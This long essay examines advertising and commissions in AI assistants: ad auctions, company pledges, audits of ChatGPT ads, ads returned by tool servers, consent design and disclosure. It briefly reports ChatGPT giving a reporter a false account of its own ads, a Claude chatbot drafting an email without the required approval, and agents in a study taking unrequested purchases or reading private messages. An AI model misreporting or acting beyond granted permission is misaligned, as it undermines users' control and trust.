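The best assignment gives the flights slot to the airline and the hotels slot to the hotel chain, for a total of 14.4 cents. The price comes from the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) auction, in which each winner pays what its presence costs the other bidders. Without the airline, the travel agency would have won a slot worth 5.4 cents to it, so the airline pays 5.4 cents. The hotel chain pays 5.4 cents for the same reason. Because a winner's own bid doesn't set its price, advertisers have little to gain from bidding more or less than a slot is worth to them. Xu and colleagues prove that this holds approximately. It isn't exact because advertisers bid on broad genres. For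 example, a budget airline makes a single bid on "airlines" and can't bid differently for a family holiday and a business trip.

The auction maximises what Xu and colleagues call social welfare, the sum of advertiser and platform utility. In the example, the platform collects 10.8 cents and the two winning advertisers gain 3.6 cents between them, for a total of 14.4 cents. The sum excludes the user's gain or loss. If reading the two advertisements wasted time that the user valued at 20 cents, the auction would still place them, and social welfare by this definition would still be 14.4 cents.

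Coherence helps users somewhat, since a hotel advertisement is less jarring in a passage about hotels. But it only measures how well an advertisement fits the passage, so an advertisement for a bad hotel can still score highly.

The proposal's main strength is that the model finishes the answer before the auction starts, so no bid can change that answer. Advertisers also never see the user's question. However, a platform that used the same sum to train the model that writes the answers could push it towards longer answers, which have more advertising slots, and towards answers about shopping, which attract higher bids than answers about mending a coat. Xu and colleagues point out that a platform can optimise answers and advertisements independently, but the auction doesn't require it to.

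The system seems practical, since the auction took about 1.25 seconds on a laptop in a simulation with 100,000 advertisers and 100 slots. Users may be harder to satisfy. Xu and colleagues surveyed 48 people in April 2025, and only two considered advertisements in chatbot answers acceptable. However, the survey was small and was taken before most people had seen such advertisements.

### What the companies have promised

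OpenAI set out five principles for advertising in January 2026, before it showed any advertisements. In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), it promised that advertisements would not influence answers and would always be separate and clearly labelled. It also wrote, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT", and said that it puts users' trust and experience ahead of revenue.

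When the test began in February, OpenAI repeated the promise about answers but left out the sentence about time spent. Under the same heading, "Long-term value", it instead described how advertisements could help people discover products. OpenAI presented the test as putting the January principles into practice, so the omission doesn't withdraw the pledge about time spent. But anyone who reads only the later post, which the company has kept updating, won't find that pledge.

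OpenAI listed independent answers among the things that "will always remain true", so dfewer's objection in June that the company had not committed itself to keeping the principles is too strong. OpenAI could still change that promise, though. A regulator might treat a broken promise as deceptive, but would first have to find out that OpenAI had broken it.

The Model Spec also commits OpenAI to optimising answers for users' benefit and not for revenue. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes such commitments as going beyond "directly measurable model behavior", since they concern what the company intends in training and how it deploys its models. OpenAI can also revise the Model Spec. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by thezvi, observes of the 2025 version that whoever has platform-level authority can change the other rules.

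Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think* states that Claude will remain ad-free, without even sponsored links beside conversations, because the company wants Claude to act "unambiguously" in users' interests. Axios' *Anthropic pledges ad-free Claude, with a Super Bowl shot at ChatGPT* (2026) reports that Anthropic announced this in February 2026 along with a Super Bowl commercial mocking chatbots that carry ads, so the pledge is also marketing. A summary in Damus' *Anthropic Pledges To Keep Claude Ad-free* adds that the company ruled out advertiser influence on answers and unrequested product placements, and argued that advertising would reward engagement and time spent over usefulness.

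Anthropic's constitution describes how Claude should think and behave. Under the version published in January 2026, Claude should not optimise for engagement or reliance, and should give Anthropic's interests no special weight when it advises people. It also allows deployers to restrict what Claude does for users, but not to turn Claude against them. Finke and Casper's results suggest that training has not made Claude fully follow the rule about Anthropic's interests.

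Google's approach to advertising differs between products. In AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of search results, it uses its existing auctions to sell advertisements above, below and, in some markets, within the summary. Maier and colleagues date the desktop launch to May 2025 and the expansion to eleven more countries to that December. For the Gemini app, Fortune's *OpenAI to begin putting ads in ChatGPT* (2026) reported in January that Google had no current plans for advertisements, but Quartz reports that the company has signalled they will come eventually. Meta's policy is to use conversations with Meta AI to choose advertisements. That policy covers where the data goes and includes no promise that Meta's commercial interests have no influence on the assistant's answers.

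| Position | Who can override it | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: advertisements don't influence answers | OpenAI | Placement and labels, but not whether revenue affected training |
| OpenAI: optimise for users' benefit, not revenue | OpenAI; deployers can also set objectivity aside in their own products | Answers, but not the intentions behind the training |
| Anthropic: no advertising in Claude | Anthropic | Whether advertisements appear |
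| Anthropic's constitution: no optimising for engagement, no special weight for Anthropic | Anthropic; deployers can adjust behaviour within limits | Bias across many answers, but not how it arose |
| Google: no current plans for advertisements in Gemini | Google, since this describes plans and isn't a rule | Whether advertisements appear |
| Meta: chats help choose advertisements | Meta | Which advertisements appear, but seldom which chat led to them |

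Users can't fill these gaps by asking the assistant. In AdExchanger's *I asked ChatGPT where my ads were*, a reporter asked ChatGPT why it wasn't showing her advertisements. It answered that they appeared only on mobile phones, which OpenAI said was untrue.

### What audits of live advertising have measured

*Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026), an October article for the Brookings Institution, discusses who sees advertisements on ChatGPT's free and low-cost plans. It draws on an audit the three published with Ro Encarnación in August. According to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them*, the researchers created 91 accounts to represent people from neighbourhoods with different incomes and racial compositions. Using 335 prompts, they held more than 127,000 conversations and collected 3,602 advertisements from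 191 advertisers.

Accounts representing poorer neighbourhoods were more likely to receive advertisements. The odds fell by about 2% for every extra $1,000 of median household income, which compounds to about 18% for every $10,000. The researchers found no significant relationship with race, but their sample was too small to rule one out. They could not explain the income pattern, though advertisers may have targeted certain people, or the simulated users may have talked about different things.

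The audit tested who sees advertisements. It also found that ChatGPT kept them clearly apart from its answers, which confirms the visible part of OpenAI's promise. It didn't test whether the advertising business affected the answers themselves.

*ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries*, a study by the marketing software company SE Ranking, recorded both the answers and the advertisements that ChatGPT showed for 50,006 American prompts about products and services. Advertisements appeared on 25.94% of the prompts. The answer above an advertisement rarely featured the advertiser. It cited the advertiser as a source in 3.63% of cases, according to MediaPost's *ChatGPT Serves Ads In Results On Irrelevant Topics, Data Shows*, and mentioned the advertiser's brand in 4.44%, according to Relevant Audience's *SE Ranking*.

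Relevant Audience concludes that paying for an advertisement does almost nothing to get a brand into the answer. The figures make crude product placement unlikely, but they don't show how often ChatGPT would have mentioned the same brands if they hadn't advertised. If that rate would have been 3%, advertising raised it by almost half. The way ChatGPT picks advertisements could also hide an effect. Search Engine Land reports that when a question named a brand, the advertisement was sometimes for a direct competitor, which would lower the overlap between advertised and mentioned brands even if the answers favoured advertisers.

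For the same reason, the higher figure for Google's AI Mode, which cited the advertiser in 11.53% of cases, is weak evidence that buying ads leads to citations. A company that spends heavily on Google ads may also have a website that ranks well in Google's search.

OpenAI's gradual expansion of advertising offered a better test. ChatGPT had begun showing advertisements in Brazil and Japan by August 2026, months after it did in the United States. A researcher who had recorded its answers about Brazilian hotels beforehand could check whether mentions of hotels that advertise have since increased more than mentions of hotels that don't. The comparison matters because OpenAI's model updates could also change which hotels ChatGPT mentions. This test could detect favours to particular advertisers, but would miss a general drift towards answers that are good for advertising.

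### How revenue can shape an answer that no advertiser touched

Suppose a fifth of an assistant's answers carry an advertisement, and each advertisement earns five cents. A version that resolves a question in one answer earns one cent per question on average, and a version that takes three answers earns three cents. If the company chooses between them by revenue, it will keep the slower one. This can happen even if every advertisement stays in a labelled box and no advertiser asks for it or influences any particular answer.

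The company could select versions of the AI for their subject matter in the same way. If a user asks about a draughty window, one version might explain how to seal it with things already in the house, while another might list the kinds of sealing tape on sale. The second version attracts more advertisers, even if it names no brand.

OpenAI's principles rule this out if the company follows them fully, because they commit it to optimising answers for helpfulness. But its claim that advertisements don't influence answers could be true in a narrow sense even if advertising revenue influenced which version of ChatGPT it released. Evertune's *Some brands are way ahead in ChatGPT advertising* reports that OpenAI has added tools for tracking what people do after they see an advertisement. Advertisers need these tools to judge whether their money is well spent, but OpenAI could also use the data to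 learn which kinds of conversation lead to sales.

So far, there are only predictions about whether companies will give in to this temptation. According to Communicate Online, former OpenAI researcher Zoë Hitzig argues that companies often start with strict rules and that pressure for revenue gradually reshapes them. Before they built an advertising business, Google's founders similarly expected search engines funded by advertising to be biased towards advertisers (quoted in Marschall, 2026, *Ads in Chats*).

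Companies also need people to like their product, which limits how far they can degrade it. In December 2025, for example, OpenAI declared a "code red" and postponed its advertising plans to concentrate on improving ChatGPT, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI finally pulls trigger on ChatGPT ads after monthslong delay*. But OpenAI was giving up only future advertising revenue at the time. It would be harder to pause an advertising business that already brings in a billion dollars a year.

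Commissions can have the same effect without favouring any seller. According to DesignRush, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, once said that he would never take money to change a product's placement but might charge "like a 2% affiliate fee" on purchases. If every seller paid the same rate, the platform would have no reason to prefer one airline to another at the same price. But it would still earn $12 on a $600 flight, $7 on a $350 one, and nothing if the assistant advised against the trip.

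### Advertisements that arrive through tools

An assistant can pass on advertisements that its platform never sold. Suppose a user asks for cheap headphones and the assistant calls another company's shopping tool. The tool returns five products, with links that earn that company a commission, and the assistant recommends one. The platform's advertising rules played no part in choosing the five products, and the user may be paying for an ad-free plan.

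In *Ads for Agents*, Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026) measured how often tools return advertising to AI assistants. In November 2026, they found 101,363 public servers that offered tools through the Model Context Protocol and responded without requiring a password. They then called tools that only look things up, using questions written by a language model, and searched the results for advertising.

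Pouryousef and colleagues found evidence of advertising on 579 servers, or 0.57%, and 226 of these returned advertisements during the test. The figure is a lower bound, because another 159,724 servers required credentials and the researchers tried only a few questions on each tool. It also doesn't account for how often people use each tool, which the researchers couldn't measure. One popular shopping tool could deliver more advertisements than hundreds of obscure ones.

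Where advertisements did appear, users had little protection:

- Only 9.3% of the 6,499 advertisements carried an explicit sponsored label.
- Another 42.2% gave none of the five kinds of information that the researchers looked for, such as the advertiser's name or the reason for showing the advertisement.
- In 64.9% of cases, the link hid where it led, usually behind a redirect on the operator's own website.

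The tools also changed their advertisements when a question suggested that the user wanted to buy something. When the researchers repeated a question exactly, the advertisements were almost identical, with an overlap of 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they kept the subject but changed the intent, for example by asking to buy something online, the overlap fell by 0.40. The tools' disclosures did not change with the question.

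Most of the advertisements that Pouryousef and colleagues could trace to an operator were commission links, and some may have been attached to products that the tool would have listed anyway. Such a commission, like the $60 the airline paid for a passenger it already had, needn't have changed the advice. Only nine servers added their own sponsored items, which can change which items the assistant receives and in what order. However, an operator can also leave out products that earn it no commission, and the test could not detect that.

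A label inside the tool's result isn't enough, because the model processes it as ordinary text and can leave it out of the answer. Pouryousef and colleagues propose a standard set of fields for every paid item: its sponsored status, the advertiser, the reason for showing it, the commercial relationship and the link's real destination. The app could then display these fields beside the item, regardless of what the model wrote. They would put the fields in the protocol because rules that bound only advertising networks would miss the ads on about half of the 226 servers, where operators insert them.

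The proposal relies on operators to declare their own payments, but those who already hide a link's destination may not disclose it. Apps could catch some of these operators by checking links for the codes that identify who earns the commission. A platform could also refuse to list tools that don't declare payments, but its users would lose some useful tools.

### Separate teams, subscriptions and independent assistants

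Lange's proposal to separate the people responsible for engagement figures from those who design training could also apply to advertising revenue. The advertising system could read a finished answer, as in Xu and colleagues' mechanism, but could send nothing back to the model that wrote it. The team that trains the model would not see advertising revenue, even when choosing between versions in a live experiment. dfewer wants the law to require such a separation in the software, along with independent audits. Auditors could check each experiment's record to see which metric was used to choose between versions.

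The separation between the advertising and training teams ends at the executive responsible for both. That executive can approve a longer answer format because revenue is down this quarter, without anyone on the training team knowing why. dfewer notes that Google has put search and advertising under the same senior leadership. Separation also requires the company to pay for audits, let outsiders see confidential experiments and give up profitable versions of its product. The company can't separate everything, either, because the advertising system needs information about a conversation's topic to keep advertisements out of conversations about illness.

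Subscriptions remove advertisers' money, although the company still wants its customers to renew. Perplexity, an AI search company that was among the first to carry advertisements, has been moving towards subscriptions and business customers. According to Quartz, its executives said that advertisements could make users "start doubting everything".

Users have to pay for a subscription. PPC Land's *Anthropic drops millions on Super Bowl ad savaging OpenAI's ChatGPT ad pivot* reports that Altman replied to Anthropic's commercial by accusing Anthropic of serving "an expensive product to rich people". OpenAI also lets people on the Free plan turn advertisements off in return for fewer messages a day, but dfewer, citing The Verge, reports that subscribers to the $8 Go plan do not have this option. A subscription therefore protects users only if the contract excludes advertising. *ChatGPT Shows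 Ads* (2026) reports that OpenAI promises always to offer a plan without advertisements but has left open whether other paid plans will carry them.

In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025), Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar argue that people should have assistants that they control and that don't belong to the companies dominating search, shopping and communication. Amazon has a reason to make its own assistant favor Amazon's products, while an assistant that belongs to the shopper can compare Amazon with every other seller. They call for public access to computing power and capable models, open technical standards, and rules that stop platforms from shutting such assistants out.

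Websites can shut out AI assistants fairly easily at present. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) reports that in July 2025 Cloudflare, which carries more than 16% of global internet traffic, began blocking AI crawlers unless a website allows them in. The paper argues that an assistant should have the same access to a website as the person who sent it, with limits on how fast it makes requests. Its evidence mixes two different activities, copying thousands of pages for an AI company and looking up one train time for a user. But a website may find it hard to tell crawlers and assistants apart, and it has a financial reason to block both, since neither looks at the advertisements that pay for the site.

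If independent assistants became common, some of those websites would have to charge. Bandara and colleagues suggest subscriptions that meter how much text an assistant reads, and the user would presumably pay for these on top of the assistant. Senator Warner's bill would make the largest platforms admit assistants on fair terms, but platforms and websites could still charge for their content.

An independent developer also needs income, and if that comes from shop commissions, it has the same conflict of interest as the platforms it was meant to replace. If it builds on a model from OpenAI or Google, its assistant inherits whatever preferences that model learned in training. Users can avoid both problems by running an openly available model on their own computers, but they must themselves supply the hardware, install updates and guard against commands hidden in web pages.

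## What counts as explicit permission

A user can lift an assistant's default restriction for the same reason an heir can approve a trustee's deal. But companies routinely claim that people have agreed to things, usually because they pressed a button at sign-up. If pressing a button counted as permission, the restrictions would protect hardly anyone.

Explicit permission is an act by which the user allows one named objective. It must meet five conditions: the user is informed, the permission covers only that objective, the user gives it beforehand, no unrelated service depends on it, and the user can revoke it.

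### What fails without each condition

Suppose a man plans his family's meals with an assistant, and the platform wants to use those conversations to choose grocery advertisements. If the platform asks only whether he would like a more personal experience, he may think he is agreeing to recipes without peanuts. He needs to know what the platform will do with his conversations and who gains from it, but not how the advertising auction works.

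A clear explanation doesn't help much if one setting covers several things. If the same setting lets the assistant remember that a user's son is allergic to peanuts and lets the platform use the conversations for advertising, the user will accept the advertising to get the memory. The platform will then record that the user agreed to both.

The timing of permission matters because some uses are hard to undo. If the platform targets the user for a month before asking whether he minds, he can stop further targeting but cannot undo the targeting that has already happened.

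If the meal planner stops working when the user refuses advertising, his agreement to it shows only that he wants to plan meals. The platform may require him to disclose his allergy because the planner needs that information to suggest safe meals, which it can do without advertising to him.

Finally, he needs a way to withdraw his permission, because he may change his mind or his circumstances may change. If he develops diabetes next year, his conversations about food will reveal much more than they did when he agreed. If he couldn't withdraw, a decision about this week's menus would apply to conversations he couldn't have foreseen.

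These conditions also rule out having everyone waive loyalty at sign-up, even if a company treats it as a default contract term. Someone who presses a button without knowing there is anything to bargain over gives no evidence that he would have accepted the deal. Careful requests take time and may not be worthwhile for trivial matters, which is a good reason for the company to make fewer requests but does not justify making them vaguer.

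### Consent under the GDPR

The GDPR contains the most developed legal version of these conditions. Consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and people must express it by a statement or a clear affirmative action, so silence and pre-ticked boxes don't count. The company must ask for consent in plain language, separately from other matters, and be able to prove that it was given. Withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it. Anyone judging whether consent was free must take "utmost account" of whether the company required data for a service that didn't need it.

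But the GDPR regulates personal data, not objectives. A man who consents to the use of his messages hasn't agreed to let the assistant try to keep him talking. Companies can also use data without consent on other legal grounds, including legitimate interests, which OpenAI cites for advertisements based on the current chat. European Law Blog's *A Tempting Shortcut* (2026) explains that a company relying on this ground must show that it has a defined interest, that it needs the data to serve that interest, and that people's rights don't override the interest.

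A pending reform could make this ground easier to use for AI. On October 21, 2026, the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, agreed its position on the "Digital Omnibus", a package of changes to EU digital law that includes a new GDPR article, 88 bis, on using personal data for AI. According to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* (2026), the privacy group noyb says companies would be presumed to have an overriding legitimate interest and would not need consent. Its founder, Max Schrems, warns that personalised advertising could become lawful without consent if companies use AI for it.

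European Law Blog's more cautious reading of the October 2 draft is that the three-part test would remain, but lawmakers would settle part of it in advance instead of making each company prove its case. This reading seems safer because the wording of the test would not change. Either way, the reform would make it easier for companies to use data first and let people object later, which is the opposite of a default restriction. It would affect when a company needs consent, but not what makes consent valid.

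The European Parliament has not yet agreed on its own position. In August, *Kraj cookie bannera?* (2026), in the Croatian business magazine Lider, reported that MEPs had proposed 1,840 amendments and that the lead negotiators wanted committees to vote before February 2027.

### A sample permission

The table compares an invented permission for the meal planner with what a user typically accepts in general terms of service.

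| | Permission for one objective | General terms |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Use my meal-planning chats to choose grocery advertisements | Improve and personalise the service |
| Purpose | Show me food that I am likely to buy | Whatever the company counts as improvement |
| Who benefits | The platform earns more per advertisement, grocers reach likelier buyers, and I may see more useful offers | Not stated |
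| Limits | Only chats about meals; nothing about health or other people; no effect on the assistant's answers | Broad, and the company can revise them |
| Expiry | After 90 days, unless I renew it | None while the account is open |
| If I refuse | The meal planner works as before | No account |
| Withdrawal | One tap, after which the platform deletes the advertising profile | Close the account |

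The man could read the middle column in half a minute. He still couldn't check whether the advertisements affect the answers, so the platform would need audits as well as his permission.

The limits can also conflict. For example, a request for low-salt recipes is about meals but can reveal an illness. The platform should treat such a request as outside the permission, because the user agreed to share only his taste in food.

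### Cookie notices and Apple's tracking prompt

Research on cookie notices shows that the design of a request changes the answer. In *(Un)informed Consent* (2019), Utz, Degeling and colleagues ran three experiments with more than 80,000 visitors to a German website. More people accepted tracking when they had a choice between yes and no than when they had to allow each category or company separately. Highlighted buttons and preselected options also had a large effect. The researchers concluded that fewer than 0.1% of visitors would allow third-party tracking if they had to choose by purpose and every option started switched off.

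*Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi et al., 2020) examined consent notices on 680 popular British websites. Only 11.8% met the minimum requirements the researchers drew from European law. In an experiment with 40 people, removing the reject button from the first screen raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. Adding more detailed controls to that screen lowered it by 8 to 20 points. The sample was small, but the result agrees with the much larger German experiments.

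If moving a button changes the answers of one person in five, a high acceptance rate is weak evidence of what people want. A low rate is weak evidence too, because many visitors ignore the notice. A default restriction can handle this, since it treats people who ignore a request as not having agreed.

Apple's tracking prompt is simpler. Since April 2021, iPhone apps have had to ask before they track people across other companies' apps and websites. Apple sets the wording of the two buttons, "Ask App Not to Track" and "Allow", and forbids apps to withhold features from people who refuse. In the prompt's first year, the analytics company Flurry estimated that at most about a quarter of users allowed tracking, while its competitor AppsFlyer estimated that nearly half of those who saw the prompt did. These figures don't come from experiments, so they don't show how much the wording mattered.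 But "track" is an unattractive word, and more people would probably have agreed if the prompt had said "personalise".

Apple also has an interest in how users answer, because it sells advertising too. France's competition authority fined it €150 million in 2025, partly because other companies' apps had to take users through more consent steps than Apple's own apps did. Whoever writes a standard prompt should therefore have nothing to gain from either answer.

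### Permissions for AI agents

People using AI agents often give away more data than a task needs. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 Americans to train an imaginary assistant by deciding which data it could share with various tools. A quarter of the permission questions included data that the task didn't require. Participants had read a warning that this might happen, but 97% of them still shared more than necessary at least once.

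Participants agreed to share unnecessary data 78.2% of the time when they wrongly thought the task required it, and about 38% of the time when they recognised that it didn't. This supports the condition that users be informed, but also shows that information alone doesn't stop people from agreeing to things they have no reason to allow.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tests whether setting rules in advance is safer than answering requests one at a time. Its 113 participants, all Americans who didn't work in software, each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group approved or refused every action. In the second group, an AI model let some actions through and referred the rest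 to the user. The third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

| Design | Requests per person | Unrequested actions approved when the agent asked | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| User decides on every action | 18.0 | 40.3% | 59.6% |
| Model screens actions first | 10.0 | 46.1% | 53.9% |
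| User sets rules in advance | 10.9 | 66.8% | 39.6% |

The people who wrote their own rules had the least protection, mainly because 114 of their 140 rules were "ask". Those rules decided nothing in advance, and when the agent did ask, people usually agreed. The assigned tasks didn't require private information, so a "never" rule would not have interfered with them, but only 10 of the 35 people chose it. People felt about equally in control under all three designs.

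Yan can't say why the third group agreed more often. Some of the difference may come from selection, because people who had chosen "never" no longer saw the requests they would have refused. After correction for multiple comparisons, only the difference from the first group was statistically reliable. The day was simulated and nobody could lose money or privacy, so people may have been careless. Still, "ask me each time" proved less protective than it sounds.

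Permission systems often lack a way to withdraw permission. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 proposed systems and found only six that clearly let users change or withdraw a permission. They also tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, they found no way within the app to withdraw access to a folder once a user had granted it. Old sessions kept the access, though new ones started without it.

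The Claude chatbot once created an email draft without asking, although it had a setting called "Needs approval". When questioned, it said it had inferred permission from the request. A draft is harmless, and the inference may well have been right. But if an assistant could infer permission for an objective in the same way, its platform could obtain permission from users who had never thought about that objective.

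All of these studies concern data and actions, so they don't show how people would respond if a platform asked whether its assistant could try to keep them using it longer or promote a sponsor. Such a request may be harder to judge because an objective influences many small decisions that the user never sees.

### When the assistant argues for the permission

A platform could have the assistant ask for permission. Just after rescuing the man's dinner party, it might say how much it enjoys cooking with him and ask whether it may use their chats to "find things he'll love". Zhan and colleagues found that sympathetic chatbots drew honest personal details from people without arousing much suspicion, so this would probably work. But the assistant would be using persuasion, which itself needs permission, to get another permission for its platform.

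The request should therefore appear on a separate screen, with the same wording for every user and equally prominent yes and no buttons. The assistant may answer factual questions about it but shouldn't recommend an answer. Erickson proposes that assistants ask about privacy preferences at the start of each conversation and explain the trade-off with personalisation. The explanation would be useful, but a user who had refused would have to refuse again in every conversation, and the platform would get its permission if the user once said yes while distracted.

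### When advertising pays for the service

The platform behind a free assistant has to earn money, so it can argue that advertising isn't an unrelated condition. But that argument covers only showing advertisements, because the platform can show them without choosing them from past conversations or letting advertisers influence the advice.

European law has moved towards a similar distinction. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that Meta must offer an equivalent service, if necessary for an appropriate fee, to people who refuse its use of their data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together national regulators, said in 2024 that large platforms will usually not obtain valid consent if the only alternative to personalised advertising is to pay. It encouraged them to offer a free version whose advertising is less personalised.

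An assistant could offer the same three choices. If the man can have free meal planning with either general or personalised advertisements, his choice shows whether he accepts the personalisation. The platform could give users who choose general advertisements fewer messages to make up for lower revenue, but the reduction should reflect the loss. If personalisation earns an extra $1 a month per user, charging $10 to avoid it penalises users for refusing.

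### When an agent accepts terms for its user

Suppose the man asks his agent to book a restaurant table, and the booking site requires customers to accept terms that let it share their details with marketers. Genasci Smith and colleagues point out that an agent with enough autonomy may accept a website's terms without checking with its user. A court might decide that he is bound by the site's cancellation fee because he asked for a booking, but he can't have given informed permission for marketing he never heard about.

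The agent should accept what the user's booking needs, decline anything optional, and stop if the site requires a use he hasn't allowed. Permission to click buttons on a website doesn't mean the user wants every click. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, similarly recommends separating what an agent may do from what its user asked for.

The site can't easily tell the difference at present, because an agent logs in with its user's credentials and looks like the user. Genasci Smith and colleagues want agents to carry credentials that show who runs them and what they may do. The restaurant's site could then check that the agent may book a table but may not agree to marketing. An agent should never be able to accept new terms from its own platform on its user's behalf, because the platform would then be both offering the terms and accepting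 them.

### When the user binds a later self

A student preparing for a June exam might tell her assistant to keep nagging her until then, even if she begs it to stop. The arrangement will fail on the evening she most wants to quit if she can revoke her permission at any moment, but making the permission irrevocable takes away a protection that everyone else has.

A short delay would give her some of both. She could choose in advance to have the reminders stop the day after she turns them off, which would get her past a bad evening without trapping her if she drops the course. The delay should apply only to the help she asked for. If she has also allowed the platform to use her study sessions for advertising, that permission should end as soon as she withdraws it, because a delay would benefit the platform without helping her prepare for her exam.

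### When the user is a child or in distress

Under the GDPR, an online service that relies on consent needs a parent's agreement for children under 16, though member states can lower the age to 13. Parental consent works fairly well for homework reminders, but less well when the parent saves money by accepting advertising that influences the child. A platform could avoid that conflict by never asking for such permission on a child's account.

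Distress can make even a clear request hard to interpret. A woman whose husband has just died might write at three in the morning, "Please don't let me go." Taken literally, this allows the assistant to prolong the conversation. It should keep talking to her, and may suggest calling someone, but the platform shouldn't record a lasting permission to hold her attention. Erickson thinks an assistant should adjust its behaviour when a user shows signs of psychological distress, but this requires drawing conclusions about her mental health, which creates more sensitive data. A simpler rule would protect her without a diagnosis by delaying any lasting permission until she confirms it on another day.

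### Permissions that nobody can give

Some authors would not let users give certain permissions at all. Senator Warner's June draft goes furthest, since users cannot waive its duties by any form of consent. Genasci Smith and colleagues would let users consent to extra uses of data, but mention no such exception to their rule against harmful steering. Erickson would have an assistant refuse to give advice on self-harm even when the user asks.

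The case for such limits is strongest where the five conditions can't be met. A user can't make an informed choice to let a platform deceive him for its own gain, because the deception works only if he doesn't know which statements are false. The man with the meal planner can't allow the platform to use what his sister wrote to him, because that permission isn't his to give. A ban is much harder to justify for an informed adult who would rather see personalised advertisements than pay.

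### Asking less often

If an objective is restricted by default, a platform has to ask users for permission only if it wants to pursue that objective. Many platforms would want to, though, and users who get constant requests may stop reading them.

One solution is to let people state their preferences once, in a form that software can read. Global Privacy Control, a browser signal that tells websites not to sell or share the user's data, has existed since 2020. *Digital Omnibus Proposal Could Finally End Europe's Cookie Banner Problem* (Kollnig, 2026) reports that hundreds of thousands of websites have adopted it, twelve American states require companies to honour it, and California will require every browser to offer such a signal by January 2027. Kollnig, who works on this technology, adds that online advertising has not collapsed. This is good evidence that the signal is practical, but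 it doesn't show how much the signal reduces data collection.

The European Commission proposed something similar. Its original proposal would have required websites to accept automated signals giving or refusing consent, according to PPC Land. The consumer organisation BEUC (2026) welcomed this as a real simplification for consumers, while associations of broadcasters and publishers asked lawmakers to reconsider, as Agence Europe reported in May. Kollnig says Google warned governments that advertising revenue would collapse. The Council has since removed the browser-based signals, and would instead add situations in which websites need no consent, such as measuring their audiences (Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026)). People would see fewer banners, partly because companies would ask for their consent to fewer things.

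A signal works better for refusing than for agreeing. "Never use my chats for advertising" is clear whichever company receives it, but "Always allow it" can't be specific or informed because it would cover companies and purposes that the user has never heard of. Under IEEE 7012, a technical standard for machine-readable privacy terms, the individual proposes the terms and the company accepts them, reversing the usual arrangement. These terms could express a narrow permission such as the one in the sample, but there seems to be no published trial showing whether companies would accept them or users would understand them.

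Expiring permissions protect people who have forgotten what they agreed to, but they can increase the number of requests users receive. Someone with ten permissions that each last 90 days would face about 40 renewals a year. The platform could instead let a permission lapse silently, and the user could renew it if they miss it. Genasci Smith and colleagues recommend short-lived credentials limited to one task, which would expire without anyone needing to remember them. None of the agent studies described here tested whether expiry leads to better decisions.

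Software could also learn to answer for the user. Wu, Yang and colleagues built a system that predicted participants' data-sharing decisions with 85.1% accuracy. But predicting that a user would agree is not the same as getting their permission, and about 15% of the predictions would be wrong. A platform could more safely use the system to refuse requests automatically, although some wrong refusals would stop the assistant from finishing a task.

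Genasci Smith and colleagues would require confirmation only for high-stakes actions, where mistakes are severe and hard to reverse, because asking about everything would defeat the purpose of an agent. They don't test this rule. Yan's results give some reason for caution, since people who saw 10 confirmation requests instead of 18 were no better at refusing actions they hadn't asked for. However, those 10 included small matters such as a $12 insurance policy, and people might look more carefully at a request about their mortgage if such requests came only twice a month. For reversible actions, Yan suggests a short countdown in which the user can cancel, or a way to undo the action afterwards.

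Asking the user to confirm individual actions would do little to control which objectives the AI pursues. If the AI asks only before high-stakes decisions, a commission that adds $20 to each hotel booking might never trigger a request, even after fifty bookings. The platform would have to ask the user once, before the first booking, whether commissions may influence how hotels are ranked.

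## What disclosure of paid influence can and cannot do

A disclosure tells the user, or the software acting for them, about a payment or interest behind a recommendation, but it doesn't give the platform permission to act on that interest. If an assistant writes "We may earn a commission" under a list of hotels, the user learns about the commission but hasn't agreed to let it change the order of the hotels. Booking one of them isn't agreement either, since the user may just need a room.

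Users need disclosure to give informed permission, and they still need it afterward. Without further disclosure, someone who agreed in March that commissions may influence hotel rankings can't tell in May which of three hotels is paying a commission.

Loewenstein, Cain and Sah write in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually every policy on conflicts of interest relies on disclosure. Disclosure is probably attractive partly because it lets everyone keep their income as long as they report it. AI law has also moved toward disclosure in Colorado, which repealed its broad AI Act in May 2026, before it took effect. Genasci Smith and colleagues report that the replacement narrows companies' obligations to transparency.

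### What a platform could disclose

The earlier example of two flights shows how much disclosures can differ. Flight A costs $350 and earns the platform nothing, while flight B costs $600 and earns it $60.

| What the platform discloses | Example | What the user could do |
|---|---|---|
| That a payment exists | "Airline B pays us" | Get a second opinion, without knowing how much to discount the advice |
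| Its size | "We earn $60 on B and nothing on A" | Judge how tempted the platform is |
| Its effect on the ranking | "Without the payment, A would come first" | Choose A |
| The assistant's objective | "We choose between versions of this assistant by booking revenue" | Use another assistant for travel |

The effect on the ranking is the most useful of these for a single choice, because the user doesn't have to estimate anything. The size of the payment can mislead, since the platform earns the same $60 whether or not flight B suits the user.

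Many notices don't even disclose whether there was a payment. *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain's doctoral dissertation on disclosure, quotes a notice from the brokerage Charles Schwab that the firm, its staff or its consultants "may have" positions in the companies it wrote about, which readers could have guessed without the notice.

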